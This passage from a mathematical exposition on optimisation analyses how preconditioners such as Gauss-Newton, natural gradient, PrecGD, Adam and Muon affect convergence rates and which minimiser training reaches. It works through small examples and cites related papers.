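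d/dt √L ≤ −√(μp_min/(2p_max)) ‖P∇L‖.

Since √L starts at √L₀ and cannot fall below zero, the path is no longer than

√(2p_max L₀/(μp_min)).

As before, a finite length means that the flow converges to a single point. The bound on the length is √(p_max/p_min) times the bound for gradient flow. If the PL inequality holds only in a ball around the starting point, the radius needed to guarantee convergence grows by the same factor. If the largest eigenvalue of P is 10,000 times the smallest, the radius has to be 100 times as large.

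The bound can be far below the actual rate of convergence. For example, the loss ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²) has μ = 1, and the diagonal preconditioner P with entries 1 and 1/100 has p_min = 1/100. The bound guarantees an exponent of only 0.02, but the loss falls like e^(−2t), with an exponent of 2. The small eigenvalue of P doesn't reduce the overall rate because it acts in the direction where the loss has the greatest curvature.

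### The preconditioned kernel

For squared loss, following the errors r = F(θ) − y gives a sharper rate. They satisfy

dr/dt = J dθ/dt = −JPJᵀr,

so JPJᵀ takes over the role of K = JJᵀ. The loss then obeys

dL/dt = −rᵀJPJᵀr ≤ −2λ_min(JPJᵀ)L.

This guarantee is at least as strong as the first one with μ = λ_min(K), because λ_min(JPJᵀ) ≥ p_min λ_min(K). In the quadratic example, J is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, so JPJᵀ is the identity and the exponent is exactly 2.

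Take the two-parameter network again, with loss ½(ab − 1)² and the starting point (2, 0), and let P = diag(1, 4), which makes b move four times as fast for the same gradient. The Jacobian is (b, a), so JPJᵀ = b² + 4a². The flow is

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b, db/dt = −4(ab − 1)a,

and it conserves 4a² − b², which starts at 16. Along the path JPJᵀ = 16 + 2b², which is at least 16. The guaranteed exponent is therefore 32, up from 8 under gradient flow. The estimate from eigenvalues alone would have missed the improvement. It uses p_min = 1 and the lowest value of a² + b² on the path, which is still 4, and gives 8 again.

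The preconditioned flow ends at about (2.015, 0.496) and gradient flow at about (2.058, 0.486), so P changes which minimiser the flow reaches as well as the speed of convergence.

### Rates near the manifold

Close to the minimiser manifold, the same matrix describes the flow completely. Let θ* be a minimiser at which J has rank n, let H = JᵀJ be the Hessian there, and let z = θ − θ* be a small displacement. To first order,

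dz/dt = −PHz,

with P taken at θ*. If P varies with θ, its derivative adds nothing at this order, because it multiplies the gradient, which vanishes at θ*.

Since P is invertible, PHz = 0 exactly when Hz = 0. Displacements tangent to the manifold therefore stay constant under the linearised flow, whatever P is. The matrix PH is usually not symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^(1/2)HP^(1/2). Of these, d − n are zero, and the other n are positive and equal the eigenvalues of JPJᵀ.

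A positive definite P therefore cannot make the manifold repel nearby points under the flow, but it can change how fast they approach and from which directions. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues are combinations of the columns of PJᵀ instead of Jᵀ, so the flow generally does not meet the manifold at a right angle. This is one way P affects which minimiser the flow reaches.

### Continuous time and the number of steps

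Multiplying P by ten makes the flow ten times faster and leaves its path unchanged. This saves no computation, because the largest stable step size falls by the same factor.

Near a minimiser, the usual limits for gradient descent apply with PH in place of the Hessian. The step size must stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of PH. The best fixed step size multiplies the slowest component by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, where κ is the ratio of λ_max to the smallest positive eigenvalue. This preconditioned condition number decides how many steps training needs. For the loss ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²):

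| Preconditioner | Slowest rate of the flow | Step size must be below | Condition number | Steps per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0.02 | 100 | 115 |
| 10 × identity | 10 | 0.002 | 100 | 115 |
| diag(1, 1/100) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Exact after one step |

The third preconditioner slows the fast component, which allows a step a hundred times larger. It does not speed up the slowest component in continuous time.

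In the two-parameter network, by contrast, P = diag(1, 4) quadruples the guaranteed exponent but also raises the curvature that limits the step size from 4.47 to 16.49. The condition number is 1 with or without P, because there is only one positive eigenvalue. With P and a step size of 0.05, the first two steps lead to (2, 0.4) and (2.004, 0.48), almost the same points that gradient descent reached with a step size of 0.2.

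A similar limit applies to physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) analyses a method that multiplies the errors by a weight matrix before each step. The errors provably converge to zero, but the largest allowed step size shrinks as the condition numbers of the kernel and the weight matrix grow, so it may have to be very small.

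### Gauss-Newton flow

The preconditioned kernel suggests an ideal choice of P, one that makes JPJᵀ the identity. If J has rank n, the pseudoinverse of JᵀJ does this. (A pseudoinverse inverts a symmetric matrix on the directions where it is nonzero and leaves the others at zero.) With P = (JᵀJ)⁺, the flow becomes

dθ/dt = −(JᵀJ)⁺Jᵀr = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r.

Multiplying by J gives

dr/dt = −JJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r = −r.

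Every component of the error now decays like e^(−t), and the loss decays like e^(−2t). This P is zero on the null space of J, so it is not positive definite. But the gradient has no component there, so giving P any positive eigenvalues on the null space would make it positive definite without changing the flow.

Chen (2023), in *Global L^2 Minimization at Uniform Exponential Rate via Geometrically Adapted Gradient Descent*, derives this flow from a choice of ruler. In terms of the outputs, ordinary gradient flow follows a gradient with respect to a complicated metric, (JJᵀ)⁻¹, which changes as the network trains. Chen measures distance between output vectors instead, where the squared loss is a round bowl. (His loss is an average over the N training examples, so his errors decay like e^(−t/N), which differs only in the unit of time.)

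The rate is the same for every architecture, dataset and starting point, as long as J keeps rank n along the path. The time needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore known in advance. For example, the loss falls to a millionth of its starting value at time 6.9.

The rate no longer depends on the smallest eigenvalue of K, but whether J keeps its rank still does. The squared speed of the parameters is rᵀK⁻¹r, which is at most ‖r‖²/μ if λ_min(K) ≥ μ. Integrating the speed over time bounds the path length by ‖r₀‖/√μ = √(2L₀/μ), the same bound as for gradient flow. We therefore need a ball just as large as before to guarantee that the flow stays where J has full rank. Gauss-Newton removes the slow decay, but the proof still needs the same assumptions about the network.

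### Straight lines in output space

Since r(t) = e^(−t)r₀, the outputs move along the straight line from their starting values to the targets. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024), in *Gradient flow in parameter space is equivalent to linear interpolation*, make the motion uniform by changing the clock. In our units, the new time is s = 1 − e^(−t), and

F = (1 − s)F₀ + sy,

where F₀ is the vector of starting outputs. The outputs now move at constant speed and reach the targets at s = 1. A change of clock has turned exponential convergence into arrival in finite time, which shows again how little a continuous-time rate means on its own.

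They also connect the two flows through the family of preconditioners

P_α = α(JᵀJ)⁺ + (1 − α)I,

which runs from gradient flow at α = 0 to Gauss-Newton flow at α = 1. When J has full rank, the preconditioned kernel is αI + (1 − α)K. With α = 0.1, every error component decays at a rate of at least 0.1, even if the smallest eigenvalue of K is a millionth.

### What happens when J loses rank

If J has rank below n, some changes in the outputs are impossible to first order. Chen and Muñoz Ewald show that the Gauss-Newton flow then satisfies

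dr/dt = −Πr,

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the output changes that J can produce. The flow stops when the remaining error is perpendicular to all of them, which means Jᵀr = 0. This is also the condition for gradient flow to stop, so every flow in the family has the same stationary points. Preconditioning with JᵀJ does not remove poor local minima or saddles. Chen shows that stationary points with positive loss can occur only where J loses rank, and that they generically form surfaces.

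The saddle of the two-parameter network at the origin is such a point. The Gauss-Newton flow started at (1, −1) has an initial error of −2. By symmetry, a + b stays at zero, and the error is −2e^(−t) until time log 2 ≈ 0.69, when it equals −1 and the parameters reach the origin, where the Jacobian is zero. The parameters' speed grows without limit as they approach it, because the same change in the output requires ever larger movements. Gradient flow from (1, −1) also converges to the origin, but it slows down as it approaches.

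If the network cannot fit the labels, the flow can stop only where J has lost rank. Practical methods therefore usually add damping, using P = (JᵀJ + δI)⁻¹ with a small positive δ. A component of the error with eigenvalue λ of K then decays at the rate λ/(λ + δ), which is close to 1 when λ is well above δ and close to λ/δ when λ is well below it. Damping thus limits the flow's speed near rank loss, but it also makes components with small λ decay slowly again.

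### Natural gradient with finite steps

With finite steps, Gauss-Newton flow becomes natural gradient descent for squared loss, which repeats the step

θ ← θ − ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r.

In a model that is linear in its parameters, η = 1 gives an exact fit after one step. A nonlinear network deviates from this to the extent that J changes. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, turn this into a theorem with two conditions, where J₀ is the Jacobian at the start and λ₀ the smallest eigenvalue of J₀J₀ᵀ:

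1. J₀ has full row rank, so λ₀ is positive.
2. Within a distance 3‖r₀‖/√λ₀ of the start, J differs from J₀ by at most C√λ₀/3 in spectral norm, for some C below ½.

For any step size η up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², each step then multiplies the guaranteed bound on the squared error by 1 − η. With C = 0.1, the largest allowed step size is 0.66, and 13 steps of that size reduce the squared error by a factor of a million. For a given C, this count does not depend on the eigenvalues of the kernel. As C tends to zero, the largest allowed step size tends to 1.

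Both conditions provably hold with high probability for two-layer ReLU networks with nondegenerate inputs, if the width is a large enough polynomial in the number of examples. In the infinite-width limit, natural gradient descent can converge in one step. K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix to reduce computation, also converges linearly, but the proof requires an even wider network.

Later work extends these results mainly for wide networks. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) cites a study of infinitely wide deep networks in which natural-gradient training no longer depends on the tangent kernel. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proves that damped Newton and Gauss-Newton training of wide physics-informed networks follows a deterministic limit. The theorem fixes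 the number of training steps in advance, and the required width depends on that number.

*Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* splits training into a sequence of small subproblems, each of which penalises movement away from the previous function. This approach does not need large width. A Gauss-Newton flow solves each subproblem at a rate that does not depend on the conditioning of the tangent kernel, provided that the Jacobian's columns are linearly independent and the solution stays local. In experiments on regression and a small diffusion model, this method needed substantially fewer inner iterations than first-order methods.

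A preconditioner that reduces the number of iterations may not reduce the total computation. With ten outputs and 60,000 training images, K has 3.6 × 10¹¹ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 1.4 terabytes, and solving a linear system with K would add further computation.

### Restoring a linear rate at a singular solution

The singular solutions of factorised models are a harder case because the PL inequality fails near them. Suppose we look for a matrix X with k columns such that XXᵀ equals a given matrix M of rank k*. Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang (2021) report in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent can reach ten digits of accuracy in a few hundred steps when k = k*. With even one extra column, it may reach only one or two digits after tens of thousands of steps.

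Their two-by-two example shows the cause. Let M have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let X be diagonal with entries 1 and ξ. The loss ‖XXᵀ − M‖², the sum of the squared errors over all entries, is ξ⁴, and

½‖∇L‖² = 8ξ²L.

The factor 8ξ² tends to zero at the solution, so no positive PL constant works. A gradient step of size α multiplies ξ by 1 − 4αξ², which approaches 1 as ξ shrinks, so each step makes less progress than the last.

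No preconditioner with bounded eigenvalues can repair this. Since ∇LᵀP∇L ≤ p_max‖∇L‖², its ratio to the loss still tends to zero. The preconditioner has to grow as the solution approaches. PrecGD, the method that Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang propose, uses the update

X ← X − α∇L(X)(XᵀX + δI)⁻¹.

In the example, this multiplies ξ by 1 − 4αξ²/(ξ² + δ), and the result depends on δ:

- If δ is fixed, the method behaves like gradient descent once ξ² is much smaller than δ, and the rate is sublinear again.
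- If δ = 0, the factor is 1 − 4α, which gives a linear rate.
- If δ = √L = ξ², the factor is 1 − 2α, which also gives a linear rate.

Starting from ξ = 1 with α = 0.02, gradient descent reaches a loss of about 0.00015 after 500 steps, while PrecGD with δ = √L reaches about 10⁻³⁵.

The undamped version, an earlier method called ScaledGD, works in this example but not in general. The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX can shrink much faster than the error in XXᵀ. The inverse of XᵀX then becomes so large that only tiny steps are safe, and if XᵀX becomes singular before XXᵀ equals M, the update is undefined. Damping in proportion to the error prevents both problems while still letting P grow enough to keep convergence linear.

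Their theorem covers matrix sensing, where the algorithm uses only linear measurements of M, and these measurements must approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices. The algorithm must also start close enough to the solution, and a singular value decomposition of the data can provide such a starting point. The guaranteed linear rate does not depend on how ill-conditioned M is, but it worsens as the number of surplus columns grows, roughly as the inverse square root of that number.

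In an experiment with a 4 by 4 matrix M of rank two, gradient descent, ScaledGD and PrecGD all used a step size of 0.02. When the factor had two columns, all three converged linearly, though gradient descent was slower because M was ill-conditioned. With four columns, gradient descent converged sublinearly, ScaledGD behaved erratically and PrecGD still converged linearly. Results were similar on 10 by 10 matrices with less smooth losses, which the theorem does not cover, except that ScaledGD diverged. With noisy measurements, √L no longer estimates the error well, so the damping needs an estimate of the noise variance.

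All these matrices are small, and a deep network has no single factor X to invert. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Nonconvex Burer--Monteiro Factorization with Global Optimality Certification* (Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang, 2023) extends the method to other smooth convex functions of XXᵀ. It also shows that a point satisfying the second-order conditions for a minimum is a global minimum if X is rank-deficient there, which is a reason to include surplus columns on purpose.

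### Adam and RMSProp

In practice, Adam uses a diagonal preconditioner with entries 1/(√v + δ), where v is a running average of squared gradients and δ is a damping constant. RMSProp uses the same preconditioner without momentum. The entries grow as the gradients shrink but never exceed 1/δ. Convergence results depend strongly on whether δ is zero.

*Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad, 2026) analyses RMSProp and Adam with δ = 0 and the gradient of the whole training set. It assumes that the curvature is at most H₀ + H₁L for constants H₀ and H₁, and that a PL-type inequality holds. With a constant step size, both methods then converge linearly until the loss is of order H₀/H₁. To reach a smaller loss ε, the theorem requires a step size proportional to ε, and the number of steps grows like 1/ε.

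The slowdown occurs because an undamped method moves each parameter by about η when past and present gradients are similar, however small those gradients are. On the loss ½θ², it eventually jumps back and forth across the minimum at a distance of order η. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes a step size of order √ε and about 1/√ε steps. Vaswani and colleagues prove that normalised steepest descent needs this many steps on strongly convex quadratics. Their bound for Adam is weaker and may not be tight.

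Under squared loss, an exact fit has positive curvature, so H₀ cannot be zero and there is always a slow phase. For some classification losses, H₀ is zero. With one parameter and loss log(1 + e^(−θ)), a constant step in θ removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss once the loss is small, so undamped Adam converges linearly throughout. Gradient descent with a constant step size needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, and momentum does not help. AdaGrad, an older method that sums all past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones, is also sublinear because its effective step size cannot grow. As with PrecGD, Adam's advantage depends on a preconditioner without an upper bound.

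Dereich, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, take δ positive and fixed. Near a minimiser v tends to zero, so the preconditioner tends to I/δ. RMSProp turns into gradient descent with step size η/δ, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. If χ is the condition number of the Hessian, the best factors per step are

(χ − 1)/(χ + 1) for RMSProp and (√χ − 1)/(√χ + 1) for Adam.

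RMSProp is therefore no faster than plain gradient descent, while for χ = 10,000 Adam is about a hundred times faster, entirely because of momentum. The ordinary Hessian determines both convergence factors, so the diagonal scaling no longer improves the condition number by the time these rates apply.

These rates also require very small steps. The proof for RMSProp requires η < 2δ/β, where β is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With the common default δ = 10⁻⁸ and β = 10, η must be below 2 × 10⁻⁹, while a typical learning rate is around 0.001. At ordinary settings, the method is therefore closer to the undamped case and cannot settle at such a minimiser with a constant step size. Dereich and colleagues also assume a positive definite Hessian, which makes the minimiser isolated, so the theorem doesn't apply to a manifold of minimisers.

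### Muon and the layer-wise PL condition

Muon's exact update does not shrink with the gradient, so with a constant step size the method generally does not converge to a minimiser. Theorists have dealt with this in two ways.

*Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (Beretti, Dereich and colleagues, 2026) analyses Muon as it is used in practice. This version divides the momentum matrix by its norm plus a small positive constant, then applies a few steps of a polynomial iteration to approximate the exact update. Close to a minimiser, the momentum is much smaller than the constant, so the procedure amounts to multiplying the momentum by a fixed number. Muon then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and attains the same convergence factor as Adam, (√χ − 1)/(√χ + 1). The constant acts as damping and has the same drawback, since it is tiny in practice and the step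 size has to be tiny too. This theorem also covers only isolated minimisers.

The other approach keeps the exact update and shrinks the step size. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, measure each layer's weights in their own norm, which for Muon is the spectral norm. The matching size of a gradient matrix is then its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Writing gᵢ for this size in layer i, the layer-wise PL condition is

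½ Σᵢ gᵢ² ≥ μ(L − L*).

The nuclear norm is never smaller than the Euclidean norm of the entries, so the ordinary PL inequality implies this condition with the same μ.

The smoothness assumption is also layer-wise. Per unit of movement in layer i, the layer's gradient changes by at most Aᵢ + Bᵢgᵢ, where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are constants. If every Bᵢ is zero, a step of size gᵢ/Aᵢ in each layer lowers the loss by at least Σᵢ gᵢ²/(2Aᵢ). The layer-wise PL condition then implies that each step multiplies L − L* by at most 1 − μ/A, where A is the largest Aᵢ, which is the usual linear rate with μ and A defined using layer-wise norms.

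When the Bᵢ are positive, the analysis by Riabinin and colleagues gives only a sublinear rate, with a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. *Convergence Analysis of Muon-type Methods with Inexact LMO in the Degenerate Case* (2026) improves this to a linear rate, under some restrictions on the remaining error terms, and allows the update to be inexact. With a relative error of e in the update, the step size in layer i is

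(1 − e)gᵢ / ((1 + e)²(Aᵢ + Bᵢgᵢ)).

An error of 10% thus reduces the step size by about a quarter. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, also finds that less precise updates need smaller steps, and confirms this by training a small language model. For random batches, *On the Convergence of Muon and Beyond* (2025) proves convergence rates under the PL inequality for variants of Muon that include the approximate update and weight decay.

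The step-size formula also suggests why practitioners can train with steps that do not shrink with the gradient. When Riabinin and colleagues estimated Aᵢ and Bᵢ while training a small language model and an image classifier, Aᵢ came out close to zero in every layer. The step size gᵢ/(Aᵢ + Bᵢgᵢ) is then close to the constant 1/Bᵢ, which nearly matched the step sizes that other researchers had found by tuning. But Aᵢ cannot be exactly zero if the loss has a minimiser at finite parameter values, because the gradient is zero there and the assumption would then force it to be zero everywhere. The estimates therefore describe the part of training in which gradients are still large, and the linear rate near an exact fit to the data depends on a small Aᵢ that could hardly be detected in those estimates.

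## Which minimiser the preconditioned flow reaches

In the two-parameter network, changing P moved the endpoint only slightly. For overparameterised linear regression, an exact formula for the endpoint shows how large the effect can be.

### An exact answer for linear regression

Let F(θ) = Xθ, where the n rows of X are the training inputs and are linearly independent. The Jacobian is X everywhere. If P is constant, the velocity −PXᵀr is always a combination of the columns of PXᵀ, so the total displacement from the start θ₀ is PXᵀc for some vector c. The endpoint has to fit the data, which means Xθ₀ + XPXᵀc = y. Solving for c gives

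θ∞ = θ₀ + PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xθ₀).

The limit θ∞ is the exact solution nearest to the start if the length of a displacement v is √(vᵀP⁻¹v). Any other solution differs from θ∞ by some w with Xw = 0. The displacement from the start to θ∞ is PXᵀc, which is perpendicular to w in the corresponding inner product because (PXᵀc)ᵀP⁻¹w = cᵀXw = 0. By Pythagoras' theorem, the other solution is farther from the start. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) gives both results for a start at zero.

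For a single training example x = (1, 2) with target 5, the solutions form the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5. Starting at θ = 0, the flow moves along Px until it meets that line.

| Preconditioner | Endpoint | Prediction on the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 2) | 1 |
| diag(4, 1) | (2.5, 1.25) | 2.5 |
| Rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) | (−1, 3) | −1 |

All three fit the training example exactly. With a suitable P, the flow can reach any exact solution. If v is the displacement from θ₀ to the chosen solution and b = y − Xθ₀ is not zero, then v · Xᵀb = ‖b‖² > 0. Some positive definite matrix therefore maps Xᵀb to v, and the flow with that P ends at the chosen solution. The training data fix the predictions only for linear combinations of the training inputs. Every exact solution predicts 10 on (2, 4), for example, but the prediction on (1, 0) can be any number.

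### Preconditioners that leave the endpoint unchanged

The rows of X span an n-dimensional subspace of parameter space. Gradient flow stays in the translate of this subspace that passes through θ₀, which contains exactly one solution. If P maps the subspace to itself, the preconditioned flow stays in the same translate and ends at the same solution, though it may take a different path.

Damped Gauss-Newton has this property, because

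(XᵀX + δI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is a combination of the training inputs. In the example with δ = 1, the preconditioner turns x = (1, 2) into (1, 2)/6, so it changes only the speed of the flow. Amari and colleagues note that full-matrix AdaGrad, which uses the whole matrix of accumulated gradient products rather than only its diagonal, also ends at the gradient-flow solution.

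Natural gradient can reach a different minimiser from gradient flow if its Fisher matrix is computed from the whole data distribution instead of the training set. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the preconditioner is Σ⁻¹, and from a zero start the flow reaches the exact solution with the smallest θᵀΣθ, which is the mean squared output on new inputs. The matrix diag(4, 1) in the example equals Σ⁻¹ if the two input coordinates are uncorrelated with variances ¼ and 1. The flow then ends at a solution with a mean squared output of 3.125, compared with 4.25 for gradient flow. Amari and colleagues saw the same contrast in small neural networks, where gradient descent tended to give small parameters and natural gradient small outputs.

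Some nonlinear preconditioners also keep updates in the span of the inputs. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) studies linear models with several outputs, whose weights form a matrix. Each column of the gradient matrix G is a linear combination of training inputs, and multiplying G on the right by another matrix preserves this. A smoothed variant of Muon, with update G((GᵀG + εI)^(−1/2) + ε′I) for positive ε and ε′, therefore converges to the same weights as gradient descent. Gradient clipping and normalised gradient descent do too, because they change only the length of the gradient. Adam rescales individual entries, which usually takes the update out of the span.

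### Oblique projection onto a curved manifold

For a nonlinear network the formula holds only close to the minimiser manifold. Let Φ_P(θ) be the point that the preconditioned flow reaches from θ. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, use this map to study Adam near the manifold. At a minimiser θ* where J has rank n, the linearised flow gives

Φ_P(θ) ≈ θ* + (I − PJᵀ(JPJᵀ)⁻¹J)(θ − θ*),

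with J and P taken at θ*. The matrix in brackets keeps displacements tangent to the manifold and removes those along the columns of PJᵀ. It is therefore a projection onto the tangent directions, but an oblique one: the flow approaches along P times the normal directions. With P equal to the identity, the projection is orthogonal.

The two-parameter network has J ≈ (1, 1) near (1, 1). Starting from (1.1, 1), gradient flow moves approximately along (1, 1) and should end near (1.05, 0.95). With P = diag(1, 4), the flow from the same point moves approximately along (1, 4) and should end near (1.08, 0.92). The exact endpoints are (1.054, 0.949) and (1.083, 0.923), respectively.

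Near the manifold, Gauss-Newton flow projects its starting point orthogonally onto the manifold to first order, for the same reason that it leaves the endpoint of linear regression unchanged. From farther away it can end somewhere else, because the row space of J changes with θ. Two flows that take different paths can therefore reach different minimisers even if each always moves within the current row space.

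### Conserved quantities

A conserved quantity can determine the endpoint from much farther away. For the two-parameter network with P = diag(p, q), the flow is

da/dt = −p(ab − 1)b, db/dt = −q(ab − 1)a.

Both a²/p and b²/q change at the rate −2(ab − 1)ab, so their difference stays constant:

a²/p − b²/q = c.

Together with ab = 1, this gives a² = (p/2)(c + √(c² + 4/(pq))). The sign of a + b√(p/q) at the start determines which branch of ab = 1 the flow reaches. From (2, 0), the formula gives the two endpoints found earlier, (2.058, 0.486) for gradient flow and (2.015, 0.496) for diag(1, 4). With diag(100, 1), the endpoint is about (3.49, 0.286).

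The network computes f(x) = x at all three endpoints, so the choice of P does not affect any prediction. It does affect the curvature across the valley, which is 4.47, 4.31 and 12.28 at the three endpoints.

*Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) gives a general test, under which a smooth function h(θ) is conserved for every dataset exactly when ∇h is perpendicular to P∇L for every dataset. The function h = a²/p − b²/q passes because ∇h = (2a/p, −2b/q) and P∇L is proportional to (pb, qa), so the two terms of the inner product cancel. For a two-layer linear network with output matrix UVᵀ and separate learning rates p and q for U and V, the same calculation shows that UᵀU/p − VᵀV/q stays constant.

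Larger networks have too few conserved quantities to determine the endpoint. A ReLU network under gradient flow has one per hidden neuron, usually far fewer than the number of dimensions of its solution surface. Momentum usually removes even these. Marcotte and colleagues find no conserved quantities for ReLU networks trained with momentum. They also find none for a linear network with one hidden neuron, so with momentum, no conserved quantity like a² − b² determines where the two-parameter network ends.

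### Geometries with a closed description

If P depends on the parameters, the nearest-solution property can survive in a modified form. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, asked which methods allow the endpoint of a linear model to be described by the geometry and the starting point alone. The main positive case is mirror flow, in which P(w) is the inverse Hessian of a strongly convex function ψ of the weights w. By the chain rule,

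d∇ψ(w)/dt = −∇L(w) = −Xᵀr.

The weights may wander outside the span of the training inputs, but the change in ∇ψ(w) stays inside it. The endpoint is then the exact solution that minimises the Bregman divergence

ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀) · (w − w₀),

which is the gap at w between ψ and its linear approximation at w₀. The choice ψ(w) = ½wᵀP⁻¹w brings back the formula for constant P. A diagonal P in which each entry depends only on its own weight also qualifies, since integrating 1/Pᵢ twice gives a suitable ψ. A general P(w) is not the inverse of any Hessian.

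Mirror flows also arise when gradient flow trains a factorised model. Put two copies of the two-parameter network side by side, one for each input coordinate:

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂.

Train it on x = (1, 2) with target 5, starting from aᵢ = 2 and bᵢ = 0, and let P multiply the gradients of the a's by p and those of the b's by q. This amounts to a separate learning rate for each layer. The products wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ obey

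dwᵢ/dt = −(qaᵢ² + pbᵢ²) ∂L/∂wᵢ,

and the conserved quantity turns the bracket into 2√(pq)·√(k² + wᵢ²), with k = 2√(q/p). Each factor depends only on its own wᵢ, so w follows a mirror flow, and ψ has slope proportional to arcsinh(wᵢ/k). This slope has to be proportional to xᵢ at the end, so w₁ = k sinh s and w₂ = k sinh 2s, where s makes the output equal to 5.

| p, q | k | Endpoint (w₁, w₂) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
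|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 4 | (0.98, 2.01) | 0.98 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 100, 1 | 0.2 | (0.46, 2.27) | 0.46 |

If k is large, both products respond to the gradient at nearly the same rate and the endpoint is close to (1, 2), as in linear regression. If k is small, each product grows roughly in proportion to its own size. The second then grows faster, and the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5), where the output does not depend on the first input coordinate. The learning rates had no effect on the function of the two-parameter network, but they change this network's predictions because a single training example no longer determines the function.

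A fully connected linear network of depth two, with β = Ww for a matrix W and a vector w, is harder to describe. Earlier work showed that β need not follow any gradient flow of its own. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026) instead describes the path of β as a mirror flow run at a variable speed. The endpoint is the minimum-norm solution plus α times the component of the initial β orthogonal to the training inputs. Ordinary gradient flow on β leaves that component unchanged, which corresponds to α = 1.

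### Finite steps and other norms

Mirror descent updates ∇ψ(w) directly, so its endpoint does not depend on the step size, provided it converges to an exact solution. Natural gradient descent with the same geometry updates w itself, and its endpoint does depend on the step size unless ψ is quadratic. An example from Gunasekar and colleagues uses x = (1, 2), target 1, start (1, 1) and P = diag(w₁, w₂), for which ψ is an entropy. The flow ends at (0.5, 0.25). Taking one natural gradient step of size 0.1 first leads to (0.8, 0.6), and the flow from there ends at about (0.511, 0.245). Momentum causes the same problem if it acts on w, but not if it acts on ∇ψ(w) and training starts at the minimum of ψ.

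Steepest descent under a general norm does not always reach the exact solution nearest to the start in that norm. Sign descent, the memoryless limit of Adam, does reach it when there is a single training example and the weights start at zero. On x = (1, 2) with target 5, both weights grow at the same speed, and the flow ends at (5/3, 5/3), the solution whose largest entry is smallest. With several examples, the gradient's signs can change during training. Gunasekar and colleagues trained a three-parameter model on two examples, measuring steps by the 4/3-norm, (Σ|vᵢ|^(4/3))^(3/4). The endpoint varied with the step size, and even in the limit of tiny steps it was not the nearest solution in that norm.

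In classification with the exponential loss, early steps have less influence because the weights grow without limit and only their direction matters. If some linear classifier separates the classes, steepest descent with small enough steps approaches, from any starting point, the largest possible margin in the norm that defines it. Diagonal AdaGrad is an exception because its accumulated squared gradients stay bounded, so the first steps continue to affect the preconditioner.

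### Why a changing preconditioner is harder

If P varies with time, the displacement in linear regression is

θ∞ − θ₀ = −∫ P(t)Xᵀr(t) dt.

Each P(t) affects the endpoint in proportion to the error the flow removes while that preconditioner is in use, so the endpoint depends on when the preconditioner changes during the run. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and target 5, suppose the preconditioner switches from the identity to diag(4, 1) partway through. From the same starting point, the flow ends at (1.75, 1.625) if the switch comes when half the error is gone, and at (1.3, 1.85) if it comes when 80% is gone.

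Adaptive methods make the timing depend on the gradients, and therefore on the step size. Ghane and colleagues work out a case with x = (1, 2), target 0 and start (1, 1), where gradient descent converges to (0.4, −0.2). Their update adds to the gradient a second copy, with every entry shrunk towards zero by 1. The first gradient is (3, 6), so the first step follows (3, 6) + (2, 5) = (5, 11), which is not a multiple of x. For step sizes η between about 0.093 and 0.130, all later gradients are small enough for the second copy to vanish, and the method reduces to gradient descent. The endpoint is

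((2 + 2η)/5, −(1 + η)/5),

so every step size in that range leads to a different exact solution. A simplified Adam without momentum showed the same dependence in a regression with 100 equations and 200 parameters. The distance from its endpoint to the gradient descent solution hardly changed with the step size, but the endpoint itself did.

Under these assumptions, the distance from the start to the endpoint is still at most a constant times the corresponding distance for gradient descent. Fine-tuning that starts close to an exact fit therefore cannot end arbitrarily far from its starting point, though the constant may be large.

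The endpoint sometimes has a simple description even when the preconditioner changes during training. If every P(t) preserves the span of the training inputs, the flow reaches the same endpoint as gradient flow. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) treats factorised models in which a penalty of varying strength changes ψ during training. For underdetermined regression, if the flow reaches an exact solution after the change, that solution minimises the changed ψ. The result holds because the flow keeps the structure of a mirror flow throughout, whereas Adam's running averages do not preserve that structure.

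### Reaching the manifold without settling on it

All these descriptions assume that the parameters converge to a point. Under the PL inequality, the path-length bound guarantees this if the eigenvalues of P stay between two positive constants, but the bound applies only if the velocity vanishes along with the gradient.

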